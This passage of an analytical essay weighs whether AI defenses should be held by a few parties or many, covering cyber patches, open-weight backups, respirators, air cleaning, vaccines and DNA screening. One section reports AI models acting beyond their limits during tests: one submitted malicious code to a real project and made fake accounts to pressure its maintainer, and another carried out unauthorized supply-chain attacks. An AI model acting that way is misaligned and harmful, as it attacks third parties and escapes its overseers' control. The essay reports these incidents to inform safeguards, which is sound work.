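A supplier can also use an excludable defense as leverage without switching it off, by raising the price, demanding data, or limiting what customers do with the service. Public-good defenses also give some leverage, because people who need new patches depend on whoever keeps finding the flaws. If the AI's holders stop work, everyone keeps the old fixes but gets no new ones.

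The hospital could reduce its dependence by choosing a contractor that can switch between models. An open-weight model is a more reliable backup because its developer can't change or withdraw a downloaded copy. In AISI's July comparison, the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones, and cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. One of these open-weight models may be good enough for monitoring a network.

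But criminals can keep their copies of an open model just as hospitals can. This matters little if the model only monitors networks but a great deal if it can break into them, so an open backup makes most sense for defenses with little offensive use.

### Objections to few holders and to many

The June restrictions strengthened an existing complaint that safety had become a reason to concentrate power. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that countries now know the United States can withhold its best AI at will, and that some may turn to Chinese models instead. The restrictions also came after a public dispute over the military's use of Claude, which raised the concern that governments might use safety rules to punish uncooperative companies. Stimson offers no proof that this happened in June, but a company or country that depends on the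 model has to consider that possibility.

Stimson accepts that restricting Mythos may have been right for a short time. It mainly objects to spending money and attention on keeping models away from attackers when open versions will soon exist anyway. It favors funding patching and stronger infrastructure instead, and notes that the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. Restricting access and fixing flaws don't have to compete, since a few holders can search for flaws while the government pays for repairs. But restrictions without repairs would waste the defenders' head start, as Ee and Kraprayoon also warn.

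In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski takes the danger of AI-enabled attacks seriously but objects to a "permissioned frontier", in which a few companies decide who may work with the strongest models. One example is an Anthropic policy that silently weakened some answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the decision should never have been the company's to make. Konwinski proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons with enough computing power to work on advanced AI in the open, where more people could find mistakes.

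Managed services don't resolve this objection. If 20 firms protected every hospital and water plant in the world, those firms and their AI suppliers would still decide who could study the models and on what terms. A patch likewise protects people without giving them any say over the AI that found the flaw.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online essay, argues the opposite. It predicts that advanced AI will make some weapons cheap to build and nearly impossible to defend against. For example, an attacker could release two pandemics at once, while defenders would have to prepare for every combination. The essay concludes that a central authority has to keep such abilities from spreading, and that the kind of decentralized defense Buterin favors won't work.

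The number of holders matters a great deal if one attack can destroy everything. Suppose each holder independently has a 0.1% chance per year of causing such a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 1% a year with ten holders and about 63% with 1,000. Giving each holder extra protection would not make up for that increase in risk.

The essay also suggests that life under a few all-powerful rulers might be tolerable, because even slightly generous ones could cheaply keep everyone comfortable. A commenter replies that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and that ordinary people won political power partly because firearms let them threaten the strong. On this view, cheap offensive weapons are desirable. The reply is persuasive about the danger of relying on rulers' kindness, but it assumes that people will threaten to use such weapons more often than they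 use them. The commenter also doubts that a small group could ever defeat the strongest powers, whereas the essay's concern is a small group that would destroy everyone.

Software flaws don't fit the essay's worst case well, because the essay's argument depends on weapons that nobody can defend against, whereas people can fix a flaw, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. The argument also gives no reason to restrict a patch, a network filter or software that only detects intruders. It applies most strongly to models that can attack, and Konwinski's research commons would have to include some of those to do what he wants. More researchers might find more of the models' faults, but each new laboratory would be another place from which someone could steal a model.

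### When the AI attacks by itself

A model can attack without being asked to, which adds to the risk that a holder or a thief will use it to attack. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases they used basic methods, such as exposed passwords.

One of these incidents happened at AISI, a public body, during a test meant to make AI safer. The institute was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. According to its October follow-up, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the institute and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had left internet access on and the model's safeguards off, and it said that no harm resulted.

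OpenAI's models have shown similar behavior in simulations. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people will install. Criminals recently did this with LiteLLM, a package that many AI agents rely on, and stole passwords and other credentials from people who installed it.

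Giving the AI to one trusted holder doesn't remove this danger. It depends partly on how much the model runs and what it can reach, so one company with 10,000 AI agents may create more risk than 100 companies with ten agents each. A managed provider has to be especially careful, because its agents may be able to change settings on hundreds of customers' networks.

Holders can keep the AI off the internet while it searches code, and have a person approve anything it sends out. For shared code, the maintainer's review is a further safeguard, because an AI that sends a project useful patches could also send it a hidden flaw, which would reach the same phones, servers and routers if the maintainer accepted it.

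## How does the split apply to defenses against disease?

Most defenses against disease protect both the people who have them and others nearby, so they are harder to classify as public-good or excludable than software defenses are. The table lists five of them by who benefits.

| Defense | How it works | Who is protected | What someone can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator | Filters air through a mask that seals to the face | Mostly the wearer, but also people nearby if the wearer is infected | The respirator |
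| Filtered or ultraviolet-treated air | Traps germs or damages them with light | Everyone in the room | The equipment, or entry to the room |
| Vaccine | Prepares the immune system for a germ | The recipient, and others if it reduces transmission | The dose |
| Wastewater monitoring | Finds germs' genetic material in sewage | Everyone, if the laboratory publishes its results and officials act on them | The results |
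| Screening of DNA orders | Checks whether customers are ordering dangerous genetic sequences | Everyone, but only as well as the laxest supplier screens | Practically nothing |

### Respirators

In *Measuring the fitted filtration efficiency of cloth masks, medical masks and respirators* (2025), Tomkins, Dulai and colleagues counted particles inside and outside masks while volunteers breathed, talked and bent over. An N95 respirator and a similar Canadian model, the CaN99, kept out 97 to 98% of the particles. Certified medical masks kept out 52 to 77%, mainly because air leaked around the edges. Only four people tried each type, but the gap between respirators and masks was large.

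A respirator also protects other people from its wearer. CIDRAP's *N95 respirator gets top billing in stopping SARS-CoV-2 viral leakage* describes an experiment in which a duckbill-shaped N95 reduced the virus that infected wearers breathed out by 98%. If an infected person and a visitor both wear one, and the two effects multiply, the visitor breathes in less than a thousandth of the virus they would if neither wore one. The infected person gets none of that benefit, so people who think only of themselves will wear respirators too rarely when they are ill.

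It has been harder to show that respirators prevent more infections than medical masks do. In a trial of 1,009 health workers summarized by NEJM Clinician, 9.3% of those assigned N95s caught COVID-19, against 10.5% of those assigned medical masks, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

How people use respirators in trials may explain part of this. *Mechanisms Matter* (Ratnayake, 2026) compares five earlier trials. In two of them, staff were asked to wear masks only near patients with signs of respiratory illness, though one of the two also required masks during risky procedures. If a virus hangs in the air, or people without symptoms spread it, staff can catch it while their respirators are off. In a Beijing trial of 1,669 health workers, 7.2% of those who wore N95s for their whole shift developed a respiratory illness, compared with 11.8% of those who wore them only for risky procedures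 and 17.1% of those who wore surgical masks throughout. But the groups didn't differ significantly in laboratory-confirmed viral infections, so it remains unclear how much N95s help against viruses.

*Minimising the duration of N95 respirator use during hospital SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks* (2025) reports a larger effect. After screening identified an outbreak, wards that used N95s averaged 1.6 further infections, compared with 4.0 in wards that used surgical masks. The comparison covers only 18 outbreaks, and masks were not randomly assigned. The N95 outbreaks began in August 2022 and the others in January 2021, so differences in immunity and in the virus could account for some of the gap.

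### Shared air

A café that cleans its air protects everyone inside, whether or not they buy anything, but does little for them after they leave. Clean air is a public good within the room, although the owner can still keep people out of the café. The owner also pays for the equipment, while the benefits go mostly to other people.

Filters trap airborne particles, while germicidal lamps damage viruses with ultraviolet light. Conventional germicidal light can injure skin and eyes, so installers keep it away from people. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength and barely penetrates living cells, so it can treat the air people are breathing.

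*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the light in a room where staff clean laboratory mouse cages. The used bedding releases a mouse virus harmless to humans. Four ceiling lamps reduced the infectious virus in the air by 99.8%.

Effects on people's health have been much smaller. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 91 English care homes to receive air filters or carry on as usual. Residents had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter with filters and 1.04 without. After adjustment, the rate was 8% lower with filters, but the data are consistent with anything from a 36% fall to a 33% rise. *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* (2024), a trial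 with 135 residents, found infections in 25% of residents with bedroom purifiers and 34% of those without, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

Ultraviolet light did about as well in Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*. Lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes were associated with 9% fewer infections, though the estimate ranged from 23% fewer to 9% more. A second analysis, of the trend over 110 weeks, found a significant reduction of 12.2%, but the researchers added this analysis after the pandemic forced them to extend the trial. If the 9% reduction is real, the lamps would prevent about 92 infections a year per 1,000 residents, which would be worthwhile given that residents don't have to do anything.

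The gap between the mouse room and the care homes exists partly because people catch infections in more than one place. The Australian lamps didn't cover bedrooms, and neither lamps nor filters do much when a carer coughs while helping someone dress. The English bedroom filters also ran on their quietest setting, which cleaned 60 cubic meters of air an hour, less than twice the volume of a 36-cubic-meter bedroom.

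Far-UVC might do better, but the evidence from care homes is poor. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) found 88% fewer hospital-treated infections in a Danish home with lamps in its common rooms than in ten homes without lamps. Another home had lamps in the residents' rooms as well, but its rate was 31% lower than in the homes without lamps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the lamps prevented infections, the home with lamps in more rooms should have had at least as large a reduction. The homes were not assigned at random, each treated group was a single home, and at least one author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

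### Vaccines

A vaccine can protect people who never receive it by making it harder for a disease to spread. Let R be the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, v the share of people vaccinated, and e the share by which vaccination cuts transmission. Each case then infects

R(1 − e·v)

other people, and an outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1. That requires

v > (1 − 1/R) / e

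If each case infects three others, two thirds of people must be immune to stop an outbreak from growing, because immunity then prevents two of every three infections. With a vaccine that cuts transmission by 80%, coverage has to reach about 83% (two thirds divided by 0.8).

The formula assumes that nobody has become immune through an earlier infection, that people mix at random, that vaccinated people are spread evenly through the population, and that neither the vaccine's protection nor the virus changes. Real populations break all of these assumptions. If most of the unvaccinated children in a country attend the same few schools, measles can spread there even when national coverage looks high enough. If each case infects eight others, the required coverage comes to 109%, so this vaccine couldn't stop the disease without other measures.

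Coverage below the threshold still protects other people. The table shows what happens if the disease runs its course with R = 3, assuming that the vaccine blocks infection completely in 80% of recipients and does nothing for the rest.

| Share vaccinated | People each case infects at first | Chance of infection without the vaccine | Chance of infection with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 94% | – |
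| 50% | 1.8 | 73% | 15% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 31% | 6% |
| Above 83% | Below 1 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

When half the population is vaccinated, lower transmission reduces an unvaccinated person's risk from 94% to 73%. That reduction is a public good because nobody can charge for it or take it away. The dose itself is a private good, since a clinic can refuse someone the injection that would bring their risk down to 15%.

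If a vaccine prevents severe illness but doesn't reduce transmission, the second column stays at 3 regardless of coverage, and nearly all the benefit goes to the recipients. COVID-19 vaccines fell in between, and their protection faded quickly.

Dykstra and Yurcik point out that herd protection also reaches people who can't be vaccinated, such as some patients with weak immune systems. A manufacturer can't bill them for it, so a market will supply too little vaccination. The spillover is more reliably good than with burglar bars, which can divert a burglar to another house, because a virus that fails to infect one person isn't diverted to someone else. In this respect vaccination resembles protecting one of two linked computer networks.

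### Sewage and DNA orders

Many viruses leave genetic material in an infected person's stool, often before that person sees a doctor. A laboratory can sample the sewage at a treatment plant, measure known viruses and sequence the remaining material to look for unfamiliar ones. If infections double every three days, a warning nine days earlier lets a city respond when it has an eighth as many cases.

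The warning helps only if the city acts on it, such as by opening test sites or alerting care homes. Officials could withhold an alarming result to avoid a panic or protect tourism, and then the people whose sewage produced it would gain nothing.

DNA screening works before anyone is infected. Researchers routinely send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a good reason to want it. If 19 of 20 suppliers do this, an attacker can still order from the twentieth, so screening is a weakest-link defense. A lax supplier may gain business, since screening costs money and slows deliveries. Suppliers therefore need a common rule as well as good software.

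Researchers have already used AI to expose a weakness in that software. In October 2025, a team from Microsoft and its partners reported using AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, changing their sequences while trying to preserve their function. Screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. The team never made the proteins, so they don't know how many would have worked. They told the programs' makers before publishing, but the updated programs still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

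Every supplier still had to install the update, as with a patch to an open-source library. The researchers also withheld their most sensitive data from the publication and let a biosecurity organization decide which researchers may see it.

### Designing a vaccine and delivering it

Like a patch, a vaccine design is non-rival. Scientists in China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled the sequence for its vaccine about two days later. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the eleven months before US regulators authorized the vaccine in December, so an AI that had designed the same vaccine in an hour would have saved about two days.

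Others can copy a design, even without the inventor's help. Moderna said in 2020 that it wouldn't enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, and in early 2022 the South African company Afrigen made a version of Moderna's vaccine from public information. But this was only a laboratory batch, and vaccinating a country takes factories, ingredients, trained staff, cold storage and clinics, which people can't copy the way they can copy a design.

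By the end of 2021, about 75% of people in rich countries were fully vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with less than 2% in many poor ones (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*). In August 2022, the figure was 18% in poorer countries and 63% worldwide (WHO, *COVID-19 Vaccine Delivery Partnership*, 2022). By May 2023, it was 27% in low-income countries and 66% worldwide (COVID-19 Vaccine Delivery Partnership, final update, 2023).

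Supply was the main obstacle to COVID-19 vaccination in Africa at first. Doshi, Nsasiirwe and colleagues, in *COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage*, count 321 million doses delivered in 2021 to the World Health Organization's African Region, which has 1.2 billion people. Only 7% of those people completed a first course of vaccination that year. Another 449 million doses arrived in 2022, but coverage reached only 32% by the end of 2023, and about a quarter of all the doses delivered had not been used. Doshi and colleagues blame weak health services, a shortage of trained staff, limited political commitment, and low demand from people who no longer saw COVID-19 as much of a threat. Four countries, including Rwanda and Liberia, nevertheless vaccinated more than 70% of their populations.

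Late doses also did less good, because many people had already been infected. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models 20 poorer countries and finds that more than half of the deaths there could have been prevented if they had vaccinated people as fast as selected rich countries did. Getting the same number of doses, but as early as rich countries did, would have prevented 6% to 50% of deaths, depending on the country.

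Moore and colleagues simulated what would have happened if countries had shared all doses in proportion to population from the start. About 1.3 million fewer people would have died worldwide by the end of 2021. Deaths in low-income countries would have fallen by 39%, but in rich countries they would have risen by about 22% unless people there stayed cautious for longer. A government that answers to its own voters would find such an increase hard to accept, which helps explain why rich countries kept their doses.

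In the model, the global death rate would have been 37% lower than it actually was if rich countries had also eased restrictions more slowly. Part of this reduction is a spillover, because fewer infections give the virus fewer chances to mutate. In the simulations, the Delta variant doesn't arise while infections remain low enough. The size of the benefit depends on how people would have behaved, which Moore and colleagues call highly speculative. The model also leaves out vaccine refusals and delivery problems, which mattered a great deal in Africa.

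### Which biological AI needs only a few holders?

AI is already useful for designing treatments. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub used a team of AI agents to design 92 nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against the COVID-19 virus. In laboratory tests, two bound better to recent variants. Anyone with the right equipment can use a working design, so one holder of the AI could serve everyone.

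More than one holder is probably needed, though, because promising designs can fail. Merck abandoned both of its COVID-19 vaccine candidates in January 2021, and CureVac's first was only about 48% effective, although it used mRNA, as Moderna's did. Vaccine design is mostly a best-shot problem, meaning that the outcome depends on the most successful attempt, so a few good teams with different approaches are worth much more than one.

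| Task | Who needs the AI | What everyone else needs |
|---|---|---|
| Designing vaccines and antibodies | A few vetted teams with different methods | Factories, ingredients, staff and clinics |
| Finding gaps in DNA screening | A few vetted teams | The update, installed by every supplier |
| Recognizing new germs in sewage | Regional or national laboratories | Sampling sites, and officials who respond |
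| Cleaning indoor air | Nobody | Filters or lamps, and electricity |
| Filtering the air one person breathes | Nobody | A respirator that fits |

The argument for limiting AI to a few holders is strongest for AI that designs or alters viruses. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape antibodies can help a company choose a vaccine that will still work next winter, but it could also help an attacker choose those mutations. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. About 300 designs yielded 16 working viruses, and mixtures of these killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural version. Such viruses could treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals or plants out of the model's training data, but someone with the model and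 the missing data could try to train it on them.

General-purpose AI raises a similar concern. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is weaker than having evidence of it, but a pandemic could do so much damage that even a small chance of misuse matters. In the invented example with 10,000 parties, raising each holder's misuse risk from 10 to 1,000 lowers the best number of holders from nine to three.

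It's unclear whether better AI would favor attackers or defenders. Both still have to do laboratory work after the design is finished, and an attacker who can't grow a virus fails. But an attacker needs only one virus that spreads by itself, while defenders have to test a vaccine and get it to billions of people. No health service can do that as quickly as a phone maker can send out a software patch. So if AI speeds up design equally for both sides, defenders gain less, because design is a smaller part of their job. Faster trials, spare factory capacity and equipment that works against any airborne germ would do more to reduce that disadvantage than giving a design tool to another thousand people.

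Restricting these tools hinders ordinary medicine, which is what most of the biologists who want them work on. A developer can reduce this harm by leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data of widely available models, as with the bacterial viruses, or by running a service. With such a service, a university in Nairobi could send a target to a vetted team and get back candidate vaccines without having the model. The team would still decide whose target comes first, and a disease that affects only poor farmers might wait a long time. Funders could require the team to spend part of its time on such diseases and to publish the vaccine recipes so that any qualified factory could use them.

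### Equipment people can own

Vitalik Buterin's case for decentralized defense is strongest for defenses against disease. Respirators and air filters are of almost no use to an attacker, so the risk of misuse is no reason to withhold them from anyone. They also work against unidentified germs, and no government or supplier can switch them off remotely, as happened to Claude Mythos 5 in June.

Owners can also act before the authorities agree with them. Buterin's complaint about the World Health Organization and airborne COVID-19 applies to hospitals too. Ratnayake notes that hospital policies have treated large droplets as the main route of infection and reserved N95s for a few risky procedures. A nurse who suspected airborne spread and had a box of respirators could wear one for the whole shift without waiting for the policy to change.

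But people have to own the equipment before they need it. Protective equipment ran short worldwide during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in a shortage, one household's stockpile of respirators leaves fewer for hospitals. Buying them between outbreaks avoids this, because factories have time to make more. Some households can't afford to, and nobody can eat or sleep comfortably in a respirator. Individual ownership also does little to protect other people. Someone who feels well has little reason to wear a respirator to protect strangers, and a landlord may not want to pay for cleaner air in a stairwell. Governments could buy respirators for people who can't and pay for air treatment in schools and care homes, though the trials so far are a reason to test air treatment equipment in real buildings before spending much on it.

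Open designs help most where people can make the product themselves. Few people have a laboratory for making vaccines, but a brace that presses a medical mask against the face can be cut from a sheet of neoprene using a free template. Tomkins and colleagues tested this brace and found that a basic medical mask kept out a little over half of particles without it and about 85% with it.
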